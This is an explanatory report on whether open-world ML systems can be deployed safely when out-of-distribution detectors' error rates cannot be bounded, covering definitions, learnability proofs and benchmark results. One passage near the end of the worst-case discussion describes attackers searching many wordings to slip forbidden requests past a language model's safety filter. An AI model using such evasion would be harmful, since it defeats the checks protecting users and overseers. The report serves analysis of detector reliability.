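# Whether open-world systems can be deployed safely when false positive rates have no bound under distribution shift

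## What is an open-world system, and what counts as a false positive?

An open-world system is one that must act on kinds of input its designers did not list or train it on. A driverless car is an example, since nobody can list everything that may appear on a road. So is software that reads hospital scans, since patients may arrive with any disease. Such a system usually contains a model that learned its task from examples and a detector meant to pick out inputs unlike any of those examples. Much of the system's safety then depends on the detector, whose error rates vary with the inputs it receives. Its makers can measure those rates only on inputs they have already collected, so it remains an open question whether anyone can deploy such a system safely, and what argument would justify doing so.

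Most machine learning relies on the easier assumption that all the data a model receives in use comes from the same distribution as its training data. Roughly, this means that the same kinds of thing appear, in the same proportions, and look the same way. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors, calls this the closed-world assumption.

Dietterich (2024), in the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, describes a case from his own work where the premise failed. The project assessed the health of streams by counting the insects in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of insect, and a classifier trained on photographs of them was right about 90% of the time. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves and rubbish. The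 classifier assigns one of its 54 labels to all of these. In 2011 the group made a simple estimate of how well the system could tell new classes from old ones. At the setting where it mistook new for old as often as old for new, both error rates were 20%. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until the problem of new classes was dealt with.

### A brain scan that fits neither answer

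*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) gives a hypothetical medical example. A classifier trained on brain scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease receives a scan of someone with a different disease.

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify MRI scans as "normal" or "Alzheimer's", then gave it scans with stroke damage. The network outputs a probability for each class, and the two add up to 1, so it can't classify a scan as "something else". Its outputs for "normal" on the stroke scans were nearly identical to those on the kinds of scan it had learned, so a doctor reading them would have had no hint that anything was odd.

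The open-world version of the same product also sends the scan to a detector. If the detector accepts the scan, the system uses the classifier's answer. If the detector flags it, the system uses a fallback, which is whatever it does after an alarm. It might stop, switch to a simpler controller, or hand over to a person, which is the natural choice for a brain scan.

A scan is a known input if the training data includes scans of its kind, and a novel input otherwise. Researchers call these in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists five fields that study the subject under separate names, including anomaly detection and open-set recognition, and treats them all as versions of one problem.

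Safety engineering also assumes a closed world. As Dietterich describes the usual procedure, engineers define the task and the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system should work. They list the known hazards, put a margin of safety around each, and optimise the design within those margins. An unlisted hazard gets no margin, and the optimisation may well have pushed the design right up against it.

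### Score and threshold

A detector is a scoring rule plus a cut-off. Vishwakarma and colleagues write the rule as a function *g* that turns each input *x* into a number, with higher numbers for more familiar inputs. The detector accepts *x* as known if *g*(*x*) is above a threshold λ and flags it otherwise. (Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, turn the scale round, so that high means novel. Nothing of substance depends on the direction.)

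Researchers have tried many scoring rules. The simplest uses the classifier's highest probability, on the theory that it will be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Others measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. Dietterich favours a rule based on the largest raw output before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. He argues that this rule works because familiar features are missing, not because the network recognises new ones. If a network has not been trained on elephants, an elephant appears novel because its head does not activate the features of familiar animals, while the trunk and tusks contribute little. A known animal with an added feature, such as an elephant with wings shown to a network trained on elephants, would therefore pass as known.

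Developers usually choose λ using only known inputs, because they have plenty of these before deployment and few novel ones. They score a batch of known inputs kept out of training and set λ so that 95% of the batch scores above it. The detector will then wrongly flag 5% of known inputs as novel, as long as known inputs keep resembling that batch. This procedure does not control how many novel inputs get past the detector.

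### New kinds, and known kinds that change

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs developers used to build a system and the inputs it receives in use. The term covers two quite different cases.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both kinds of shift with a classifier trained to recognize dogs and cats. It may be given a picture of a fox, which is neither. Or it may be given a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when all the dogs in training sat on grass, and "dog" is still the right answer. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) draws the same distinction between a system that has no concept of a bicycle and one that has learned every kind of object around it but has to work at night. It treats the two shifts as independent, so a system can face either or both at once.

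Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, supply a definition. Suppose a share α of the inputs in use is novel. Then the distribution in use is a mixture,

$$P_{\text{use}} = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{known}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{novel}}.$$

New classes appear when α rises above zero. Background shift occurs when $P_{\text{known}}$ differs from the distribution of the training data, whatever the value of α. The known classes may change in proportion, appearance, or both. For example, if a system reads tissue slides for tumours, a tumour type absent from training is novel, while slides of familiar tumours from another part of the world introduce background shift. In the brain-scan study, Gutbrod and colleagues produced background shift by withholding every scan from one scanner model until the test.

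Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a known kind of input whose appearance has changed. Zhang and colleagues think it should not, since a blurry photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. Gutbrod and colleagues think it should, at least in medicine, where training data are scarce and a classifier may well fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Both positions are reasonable, and the boundary is partly a matter of choice. Gutbrod and colleagues also class CT scans as novel when the network was trained on MRI scans of the same people with the same diagnoses, because the brain shrinkage that indicates Alzheimer's is harder to see on CT. This report counts a familiar kind as known even when its appearance shifts, so an alarm on it is a false positive, although such an alarm sometimes spares the patient a wrong diagnosis.

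### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

In statistics a "positive" is whatever the test is looking for. Researchers on detectors have never agreed what that is.

Some researchers use the detector to find novel inputs, so a false positive is a known input that it flags as novel. An engineer or a clinician would also expect the term to mean this. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) use it this way in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, as do Zhang and colleagues and Chaudhari and colleagues.

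Other researchers treat known inputs as the positives, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector accepts as known. Yang and colleagues and Vishwakarma and colleagues use this definition, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. The first OpenOOD benchmark and its version 1.5 therefore use opposite definitions, although several people worked on both.

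Some works mix the two conventions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), another survey, defines the false positive rate as the share of novel inputs that a detector classifies as known. It then says this rate measures a model's propensity for "false alarms", but the rate as defined measures missed novel inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues define novel inputs as the positives and report the false positive rate at the point where the detector handles 95% of known inputs correctly. Under that definition, the rate would be 5% for every detector in the study. Their results vary widely across detectors, so they must be reporting the share of novel inputs classified as known.

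A brain-scan detector with "a false positive rate of 40%" might send 40% of ordinary scans to a radiologist unnecessarily, or it might pass 40% of strokes as normal, depending on which class counts as positive. Vishwakarma and colleagues regard the second kind of mistake as more catastrophic in safety-critical work, which seems right for a hospital.

The rest of this report uses two terms instead of "false positive". A missed novelty is a novel input that the detector accepts as known. A false alarm is a known, harmless input that the detector flags as novel or dangerous.

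### The two errors in numbers

An example shows how the two errors differ. Vishwakarma and colleagues illustrate their method with known inputs whose scores follow N(4,1), a bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and novel inputs whose scores follow N(0,1). The usual practice puts the threshold at 4 − 1.645 = 2.355, because 95% of the area under a bell curve lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

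| Known scores | Novel scores | Threshold | False alarms | Missed novelties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(4,1) | N(0,1) | 2.355 | 5% | 0.9% |
| N(4,1) | N(3,1) | 2.355 | 5% | 74% |
| N(3,1) | N(0,1) | 2.355 | 26% | 0.9% |
| N(4,1) | N(3,1) | 4.645 | 74% | 5% |

The first row shows the system on the day of its tests, when its results look excellent. In the second row, a different novel disease has appeared whose scans more closely resemble the known ones, and the unchanged detector now misses about 74% of the novel scans. In the third row, the novel scans are the same as in the first, but the hospital has bought a new scanner that lowers the scores of the known scans by one point. The false alarm rate rises to about 26%, while the rate of missed novel scans stays the same as in the first row.

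With the threshold fixed, the missed-novelty rate can change only if the novel inputs change, and the false-alarm rate can change only under background shift. The proportion of novel inputs affects neither rate, though it affects how many people get hurt. For 1,000 scans of which 300 are novel, the mix in the original illustration, the first row means 35 false alarms and about 3 missed novelties, while the second means the same 35 false alarms and about 222 misses. The hospital might not notice the difference, because the radiologist sees the scans that the detector flags, and the misses are not flagged.

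To bring the second row's missed novelties back down to 5%, the hospital would have to raise the threshold λ to 4.645, and the detector would then flag 74% of the known scans (the last row). Because the scores of known and novel scans overlap, moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other.

The example also shows how conflicting definitions of "false positive" can go unnoticed. Many papers report a figure called FPR@95. For Yang and colleagues, it is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. Under the definition in Hendrycks and colleagues, it is the share of known inputs the detector flags when it flags 95% of novel ones. In the first row, both are 0.9% because the known and novel scores have the same spread. If the novel scores instead have a standard deviation of 2, the first definition gives 12% and the second gives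 24% for the same detector and data.

### What "unbounded" means

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so "unbounded" here means that nobody can guarantee, before deployment, any limit below 100%.

If the novel scores follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation 1, the detector misses a share Φ(*m* − 2.355) of them, where Φ(*x*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *x*. That share is 74% at *m* = 3, 95% at *m* = 4, and 99.99% at *m* = 6. The developers chose the threshold of 2.355 without knowing *m*, so their choice does not limit the share missed.

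Novel inputs sometimes score higher than known ones. Gutbrod and colleagues also trained a network to name surgical instruments. When it labeled images of the kind it was trained on as "grasper", its average confidence was 79%. When it gave the same label to images from robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data, its average confidence was 94%. A detector that used this confidence as its score would have rated the new instruments as more familiar, on average, than the real graspers.

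The 5% false-alarm rate is likewise guaranteed, give or take sampling error, only for known inputs like those in the calibration batch. The guarantee no longer holds once background shift begins. Testing on a sample of novel inputs is of limited help because, as Vishwakarma and colleagues point out, the novel inputs that arrive later may differ from those in the sample.

A given detector may still do well, since a rate with no bound may stay at 1% for years. One of the two rates can also be forced down, because a detector that flags everything never misses a novelty. But that detector sends every scan to the radiologist, which, as Vishwakarma and colleagues remark, defeats the purpose of having the model. For a detector that accepts enough inputs to be worth installing, the problem is harder. Chaudhari and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee to do better than chance without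 some assumption about how the known inputs may shift.

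## Why can no error rate be guaranteed before deployment?

Once developers have chosen the scoring rule and the threshold, a detector accepts a fixed region of inputs, *A*, and flags everything else. It misses every novel input if they all fall inside *A*, and it flags every known input if they all move outside *A*. The detector's design can't rule out either case unless *A* is empty or covers every input.

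This argument is nearly trivial, and it proves less than it seems to, because it starts from a finished detector and then picks inputs that defeat it. A developer could reply that a better method or more training data would produce a region that fits the known inputs so closely that almost no novel input falls inside it. Answering that reply requires asking whether any procedure for building detectors, given any amount of data, would perform well regardless of which inputs came later.

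### What a guarantee would require

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, put the question in the terms of learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much data a learning procedure needs. They define a domain as a distribution of known inputs paired with a distribution of novel ones, mixed in some proportion. A domain space is the collection of domains that the developers want to be ready for. A hypothesis space is the collection of detectors that training can produce, such as all those obtainable by adjusting the weights of a particular neural network. (Their detectors also sort the known inputs into classes. The argument is easier to follow with a single known class, so that is the version given here.)

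If a share α of the inputs is novel, a detector *h* has the expected error

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{known}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{novel}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{known}}$ is its false-alarm rate and $R^{\text{novel}}$ its missed-novelty rate. The training procedure receives *n* known inputs and no novel ones. Detection is learnable in a domain space if some procedure gets, on average, within ε(*n*) of the best detector in the hypothesis space, where ε(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows and the same ε(*n*) holds for every domain in the space. That last requirement is what makes the result usable before deployment, because the developers can work out ε(*n*) without knowing which domain they will meet.

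Fang and colleagues then find a condition that must hold whenever detection is learnable and the developers don't know α in advance:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{known}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\text{novel}}(h).$$

Here "inf" means the lowest value that detectors in the hypothesis space can reach or approach. The condition is needed because training data without novel inputs carry no information about α, so the procedure returns the same detector whether α will be zero or close to one. That detector must come close to the lowest possible false-alarm rate, because only false alarms count if α is zero. It must also come close to the lowest possible missed-novelty rate, because α could be close to one.

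No error rate can be guaranteed before deployment when known and novel inputs overlap. In the earlier example, known scores are distributed as N(4,1) and novel ones as N(3,1). Suppose detectors can use only this score. The right-hand side of the equation is zero, because accepting every scan raises no false alarms and flagging every scan misses no novel ones. But if half the scans are novel, the best threshold is 3.5, where both error rates are 31%, so the left-hand side is 0.31. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over the space of all domains for any hypothesis space that contains at least two different detectors.

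The problem is already present in how inputs are ranked, before anyone chooses a threshold. Many researchers avoid choosing one by reporting the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen novel one. Fang and colleagues prove a matching impossibility result for the AUC.

Overlap is a harsh test, because if a new disease produces scans identical to those of a known one, no radiologist could tell them apart either. The more interesting domain space contains only domains in which known and novel inputs never coincide, so a perfect detector exists in principle. Even there, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the hypothesis space, the set of available detectors, meets three fairly mild conditions: every input is flagged by at least one detector, there is no finite limit on how many inputs a detector can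 accept, and the VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally ensures that learning succeeds in ordinary classification, but it does not here. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, a guarantee over this space is possible only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, so a procedure can succeed by accepting only the exact images in its training set, once it has collected enough of them. But there are about 10<sup>24,082</sup> possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, so this procedure is of no practical use to a hospital.

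Fang and colleagues also consider a more realistic restriction, in which the known inputs can follow only a finite number of distributions, since developers only ever have a finite number of datasets. For inputs within a bounded range, detection is then learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, one detector is close to the best possible both on the known inputs and against every novel distribution that might accompany them. This result shows that detection can sometimes be learned, but applying it requires someone to specify which novel distributions might occur. Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm should be expected to work universally and that different settings need different ones.

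### A gap too small to find

The proof for non-overlapping inputs depends on the limits of the hypothesis space, but a more flexible model does not remove the problem. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow every possible detector and show that a guarantee is still impossible if the only assumption is that known and novel inputs never coincide. This holds even for what they call non-uniform learnability, where the procedure may draw any number of known inputs, with no limit set in advance, provided that it eventually stops. Uniform learnability is stricter because it requires a single sample size that works for every domain.

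The core of the proof compares two cases. In the first, the known inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. In the second, no known input falls in a tiny gap in that interval, and all the novel inputs are at one point *y* inside the gap. If the gap is a millionth of the interval wide, a sample of 1,000 known inputs from the first case has a 99.9% chance of containing nothing from that stretch. The training data will therefore almost always look the same in both cases, and the procedure will return the same detector.

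Let *p* be the share of the interval that this detector accepts on average. If there is no gap, the detector flags a share 1 − *p* of the known inputs, and its expected error is at least (1 − α)(1 − *p*). Since *p* is the average over all points in the interval, some point is accepted with probability at least *p*. If the gap and the novel inputs are there, the expected error is at least about α*p*. Raising *p* lowers the first bound and raises the second. The larger of the two is smallest when *p* = 1 − α, where both are about α(1 − α).

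This floor is high compared with the error of a system with no detector, which accepts everything and has an error of α. When 30% of inputs are novel, the floor is 21% and the error without a detector is 30%. When 1% are novel, the figures are 0.99% and 1%. Novel inputs are presumably rare for a road vehicle, and at the 1% rate no procedure can be guaranteed to remove more than a hundredth of the errors that accepting everything would cause.

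The procedure lacks data on novel inputs, and more known inputs do not make up for that, because for any finite sample there is always a smaller gap. This difficulty remains even when the correct detector is simple. In the example, the correct detector is "accept everything between 0 and 1 except one point", and the family of all such detectors has a VC dimension of 1, which is about as simple as a family can be. Garov and Chaudhuri use the example to disprove an earlier conjecture, by Fang and others, that learning is possible whenever a simple enough family contains a perfect detector.

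### Distance, size and shape

If the gap is the problem, assuming that it is not small should solve it. Garov and Chaudhuri work out what follows from several such assumptions. In the table, "separate" means that the region where known inputs can occur does not touch the region where novel inputs can occur.

| Assumption | Does enough data always suffice? | Can developers say in advance how much? |
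|---|---|---|
| Separate regions | No | No |
| Regions at least a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie within a region of known size |
| Separate regions, and the known or the novel inputs have a density of known smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie within a region of known size |
| Separate regions, the known one convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| Separate regions, the known one convex, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even if the region's size is known |

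The minimum distance means that every novel input lies further than τ from every known one, so a detector that accepts any input within τ of some training example and flags the rest never misses a novelty. It raises false alarms where the training examples are sparse, but these become rarer as the examples fill in the region.

Size matters because the known inputs might otherwise be scattered over any number of distant islands. However many examples the developers had collected, there could be more islands that they had not reached, and a new island of known inputs looks just like a new island of novel ones. If the whole known region has a diameter below some known *R*, the developers can divide it into small cubes and wait until the training examples have reached every cube that matters. The proof needs fewer than

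$$M = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{d}\,R}{\tau}\right)^{d}$$

cubes in *d* dimensions, and (*M*/ε) ln(*M*/ε) examples to bring the false-alarm rate down to ε. With *R* = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, that comes to about 900,000 examples in two dimensions. In ten dimensions it comes to about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. These numbers are sufficient and may not be necessary, but they show how little a guarantee of this kind may be worth for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

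A smooth density has much the same effect as a distance between known and novel inputs. If the density of known inputs falls gradually to zero at the edge of their region, few of them lie right beside novel ones, so a detector can flag that margin with few false positives. Convexity, meaning that anything on a straight line between two known inputs is also known, is less helpful. It lets the detector accept whatever lies between its training examples, but nearly all the known inputs might lie on the rim of a circle. A polygon drawn through any finite number of points on the rim contains almost none of the rest of the rim, so the detector would flag nearly every known input.

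In practice, developers measure distance in a network's internal representation, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs may have no minimum distance between them even when people see an obvious difference. For example, the confidence scores of the surgical classifier in the previous section had no minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar instruments.

### A ceiling on the share of novel inputs

Another kind of assumption concerns what proportion of inputs are novel. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) starts from the insect problem that its co-author Dietterich has described. Entomologists may not know which species a net will catch, but they may well have a reasonable idea of what percentage will be new.

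The method needs two samples. One is clean and contains only known inputs, while the other comes unlabelled from the stream that the system will face and contains a share α of novel inputs. At any given threshold, let $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{mixed}}$ be the shares of the two samples that the detector accepts. The mixed sample consists of known and novel inputs in the proportions 1 − α and α, so the missed-novelty rate must be

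$$\frac{a_{\text{mixed}} - (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{clean}}}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose that α, the share of novel inputs in the mixed sample, is 10%, and that the detector accepts 90% of the clean sample and 81.5% of the mixed one. The known inputs account for 0.9 × 90% = 81% of the mixed sample. The remaining 0.5% must be novel inputs that the detector accepted, which is 5% of all the novel inputs. The developers can calculate this rate without identifying any of the novel insects, and can then move the threshold until the rate is as low as they want.

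If developers know only a ceiling on α, they put the ceiling into the formula. With a ceiling of 20%, the same figures would give a missed-novelty rate of 47.5%, so the developers would choose a stricter threshold than necessary and get more false alarms. The guarantee would still hold, provided that the detector scores novel inputs as at least somewhat more unusual than known ones. Using a supposed ceiling that is below the true α is dangerous because it makes the missed-novelty rate look too low. A figure of 9.5%, half a percentage point below the true α, would give a rate of about 0.5% when the real one is 5%.

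The amount of data also depends heavily on α. To be sure with probability 1 − δ that the missed-novelty rate is within ε of its target, Liu and colleagues need each sample to contain more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2}$$

inputs. For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is about 315,000 inputs if a tenth are novel and about 35 million if a hundredth are. In simulations with samples of up to 10,000, Liu and colleagues aimed to detect 95% of novel inputs. The thresholds often fell short when samples were small and novel inputs rare, and generally reached the target when there were more of both.

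The guarantee covers any detector, good or bad, because a bad one just produces more false alarms. But it requires later novel inputs to come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, although their share of the inputs may change. It therefore doesn't cover a new species that first appears next year. The distribution of known inputs must also stay the same, and the mixed sample has to come from the place of use, so this is only partly a guarantee *before* deployment.

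### When the known inputs shift too

All the results so far assume that known inputs have the same distribution in use as in training. In *Birds of an Odd Feather*, Wald and Saria use a hospital example to show why this is optimistic. COVID-19 brought in a new group of patients, but it also changed the mix of familiar ones, because at first only people with urgent needs came in, and those with planned surgery returned later.

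Chaudhari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than chance in such circumstances. This holds even though a perfect detector exists and the algorithm has more information than in the results above. It has labelled training data and unlimited unlabelled inputs from after the shift.

The proof needs only four possible inputs. Translated to brain scans, suppose that there are four patterns, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. In the training data *a* is the usual pattern for one known diagnosis and *b* for the other, while *c* and *d* turn up occasionally as rare variants. After the shift, half the scans show *c* and half show *d*. Two explanations fit:

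- The familiar patients now all show *c*, and a new disease produces *d*.
- The familiar patients now all show *d*, and a new disease produces *c*.

Both explanations predict exactly the same training data and unlabelled scans, so collecting more of either can't show which explanation is right. But the two explanations give the scans opposite labels, so any detector that gets a share δ of scans wrong under one gets 1 − δ wrong under the other. One of those shares is at least 50%, so no detector beats a coin toss in the worst case.

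Earlier work found conditions under which the problem is solvable when only the proportions of the known classes change. One is that each known class has some inputs that occur in no other class, known or novel. Patterns *a* and *b* meet this condition, so it is no longer enough once the appearance of the known classes can also change.

According to Chaudhari and colleagues, two assumptions together do suffice: novel inputs never look like anything that training could have contained, and known inputs in use always do. Pattern *d* could then not be a new disease, since it had appeared in training. With enough unlabelled data from use, anything wholly foreign to the training distribution must be novel. These assumptions allow known inputs to change in frequency but not to take a new form. A new scanner whose images resemble nothing in the training data would break the second assumption, and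 the detector would treat all its scans as novel.

### How common can rare inputs become?

In the four-pattern example the damage came from rare known inputs that became common. A limit on that change gives a limit on false alarms, and the simplest version takes one line to derive. Suppose that no set of known inputs becomes more than *B* times as frequent in use as it was in training. The inputs that the detector flags are one such set, which gives

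$$\text{false-alarm rate in use} \;\le\; B \times \text{false-alarm rate in training}.$$

A rate of 1% can therefore rise to at most 10% if *B* = 10. No smaller limit holds in general, because the shift might favour exactly the inputs that the detector flags. If the rate starts at 5%, the limit is 50% for *B* = 10 and 100% for *B* = 20, at which point it no longer constrains the rate.

Developers can use the inequality to keep false alarms below 5% after a tenfold shift by setting the threshold so that only 0.5% of the calibration batch raises an alarm. In the bell-curve example, this lowers the threshold from 2.355 to 1.424. The detector then misses 7.7% of novel inputs with scores around 0, up from 0.9%, and 94% of those with scores around 3, up from 74%. The inequality doesn't limit missed novelties, because it relies on multiples of training frequencies and novel inputs had a training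 frequency of zero.

*B* is also harder to choose than it may appear, because a value justified at one threshold may be wrong at a stricter one. The new scanner in that example lowered every known score by only one point, yet it multiplied the false-alarm rate by about 5. If the original threshold had allowed a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, the same scanner would have raised it to 1.8%, which is 18 times as high. The factor grows as the threshold moves further into the tail, and for a shifted bell curve it has no maximum.

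Wald and Saria limit a difference in frequency, whereas the inequality above limits a ratio. They assume that, for every detector in the hypothesis space that flags at most a share β of the training inputs, the shift changes the share of known inputs it flags by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}/2$. They call this assumption the scarcity of unicorns, where a unicorn is an event that is rare in the training data. Under this assumption, the false-alarm rate in use is at most β + $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}/2$. For example, if β is 1% and $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ is 4%, the rate is at most 3%.

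Wald and Saria's training method looks for the detector that flags as many of the unlabelled inputs from use as possible while flagging no more than a share β of the training inputs. Most of what this detector flags in use should be novel, because rare known inputs have not become very common. Wald and Saria prove an upper limit on the detector's total error, which includes both missed novelties and false alarms. Some terms in the limit shrink as the samples grow, but the term 4$\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ does not, and in the example it alone is 16 percentage points. The two samples are not enough to estimate $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$, because that would require a set of inputs from after the shift that are certain to be known ones.

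### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Every impossibility result in this section concerns the worst case. For any procedure, the proof constructs a domain in which that procedure fails. Real inputs, such as cases of a new disease, aren't chosen to fall in the gap a training sample happened to leave. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data have convenient properties, such as a clear distance between known and novel inputs, and because real samples are closer to the average case than to the worst. Fang and colleagues also note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

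An experiment by Wald and Saria gives some evidence for this view. They took intensive-care records, hid one illness at a time as the novel one, and randomly changed the proportions of the others. Their method ranked the hidden cases better than two alternatives in 12 of 15 runs and came close behind the best one in the other three. The assumptions held only roughly, because they had not tuned β and an ordinary classifier trained with the true labels could not separate the hidden illness perfectly. The size of the errors under less favourable shifts has to be measured.

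The worst case deserves more weight when people choose the inputs. Someone who wants to get a forbidden request past a language model's safety filter deliberately searches for wordings the filter accepts, and may try thousands. The elementary argument at the start of this section comes close to describing what happens to such a system.

For other systems, training data alone cannot establish whether one of the assumptions holds. The data contain no novel inputs, so they cannot be used to measure the distance τ. They also don't show what share of inputs in a future stream will be novel, or how the known population will change next year. Even assumptions about the known inputs as they were in training can be only partly checked, because a sample that fits a smooth, unbroken distribution also fits one with a very small gap.

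Support for an assumption must come from elsewhere, such as an entomologist's knowledge of a river or a hospital's records of how its patients changed through past epidemics. Wald and Saria expect regulators and specialists to help decide how much overlap between new and familiar patients is acceptable. Such knowledge can be good, but it seems likely to be better for known inputs than for novel ones, since people can study how a familiar population has varied, while a minimum distance is a claim about things nobody has yet encountered. A developer may therefore find a conditional limit on false alarms, with a stated *B*, easier to defend than any limit on missed novelties.

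## How large do the error rates become under shift?

The proofs concern worst cases, so they don't establish how detectors perform on novel inputs that weren't chosen to defeat them. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, measured this for six detectors from leading machine-learning conferences. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as birds and trucks, and set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. They then gave the detectors 1,000 images from each of several other collections, chosen to share no category with CIFAR-10, and counted how many each detector accepted. The table gives these missed-novelty rates, in percent.

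| Detector | What it scores | Digits | VOC12 photos | ImageNet photos | Internet Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Highest class probability, after a small adjustment to the image | 28.2 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
| Network Agnostophobia | Class probability, in a network trained to be unsure about sample novel images | 15.6 | 25.3 | 22.2 | 14.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest known class in the network's internal representation | 8.9 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 76.5 |
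| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the image from a compressed copy | 0.0 | 56.1 | 53.5 | 93.6 |
| Deep-SVDD | Distance from the centre of a sphere drawn around the training data | 59.8 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 97.9 |
| Outlier Exposure | Class probabilities, again with training on sample novel images | 18.5 | 23.4 | 31.1 | 24.6 |

A detector that ignored the image and accepted a random 95% of inputs would miss 95% of novel images, so an error rate of 95% is no better than chance. On the Internet Photos, which came from a web service that supplies random pictures, the autoencoder's error rate was about 95% and Deep-SVDD's was slightly higher.

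The Mahalanobis row is the most worrying for a developer. Someone who had tested that detector on the digits, VOC12 and ImageNet would have seen no rate above 10.8% and would probably have picked it as the best of the six. On the next collection of ordinary photographs, its rate was 76.5%. With 1,000 images per collection, sampling error is only about 3 percentage points.

Changes to the rest of the system had effects just as large. Song and colleagues also tested the detectors on random noise, which ought to be easy to reject. Outlier Exposure missed none of it with the first network, but missed 99.5% of one kind of noise with another network design. When they replaced CIFAR-10 with Tiny-ImageNet, a more varied set of known images, ODIN's miss rate on noise rose from 12–13% to 100%, although it missed none of the digits. Five of the six detectors missed more than 70% of at least one collection.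 The exception, Network Agnostophobia, missed at most 39% of any collection, but the Tiny-ImageNet results cover only ODIN and Mahalanobis.

The effect of damaging the images was no more predictable. Blurring and geometric distortion multiplied the Mahalanobis detector's misses by about five on VOC12 and ImageNet photographs, but slightly reduced them on the digits and the Internet Photos. Since the training photographs are clean, one might have expected blurred photographs of novel objects to be easier to reject than sharp ones.

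### Common test sets

Such results are hard to compare when each research group picks its own images and settings. Yang and colleagues therefore implemented more than 30 methods in one code base. Zhang and colleagues later tested nearly 40 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

Zhang and colleagues also found that some common practices had made detectors look better than they were. Several groups had tuned their detectors on the same novel images they used for the final test. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the sample novel images available for training came from the same categories as the novel test images, so a detector could learn to recognise those categories. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 images from one supposedly novel test set because they overlapped with the CIFAR categories.

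Even with these repairs, no method came first on every collection. Zhang and colleagues divide the novel images into "near" and "far" groups, and detectors do much worse on the near ones. For CIFAR-10 they divided the images by content, with other photographed objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. They could not do this for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so they sorted the collections by how poorly detectors performed on them. Citing the ImageNet gap as evidence that similar kinds are harder to detect would therefore be circular.

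They also ran a version of the test with altered photographs of known categories mixed in, which they think a detector should accept. All the approaches they tried performed badly on this version, which suggests that detectors respond to changes in appearance as well as changes in category.

### Newer networks

A foundation model is a network trained on a very large, general dataset before it is adapted to a particular task. Because its training data is so much broader, one would expect it to be better at distinguishing new inputs from familiar ones.

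Detectors miss fewer novel images with a large foundation model than with a network trained only on ImageNet, but they still miss many. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of novel images missed with 14 networks, using ImageNet as the known data and again setting the threshold to accept 95% of known images. Averaged over all the networks and three collections of novel images, a detector that used the highest class probability missed 66.5%. Three other scores based on the classifier's outputs also averaged more than 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from categories outside the 1,000 known ones, the four scores missed 77–82% with ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet alone, and 45–56% with the largest version of DINOv2, a foundation model pre-trained on images from across the internet. On close-up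 photographs of textures, they missed 52–66% with ResNet-50 and 33–48% with DINOv2.

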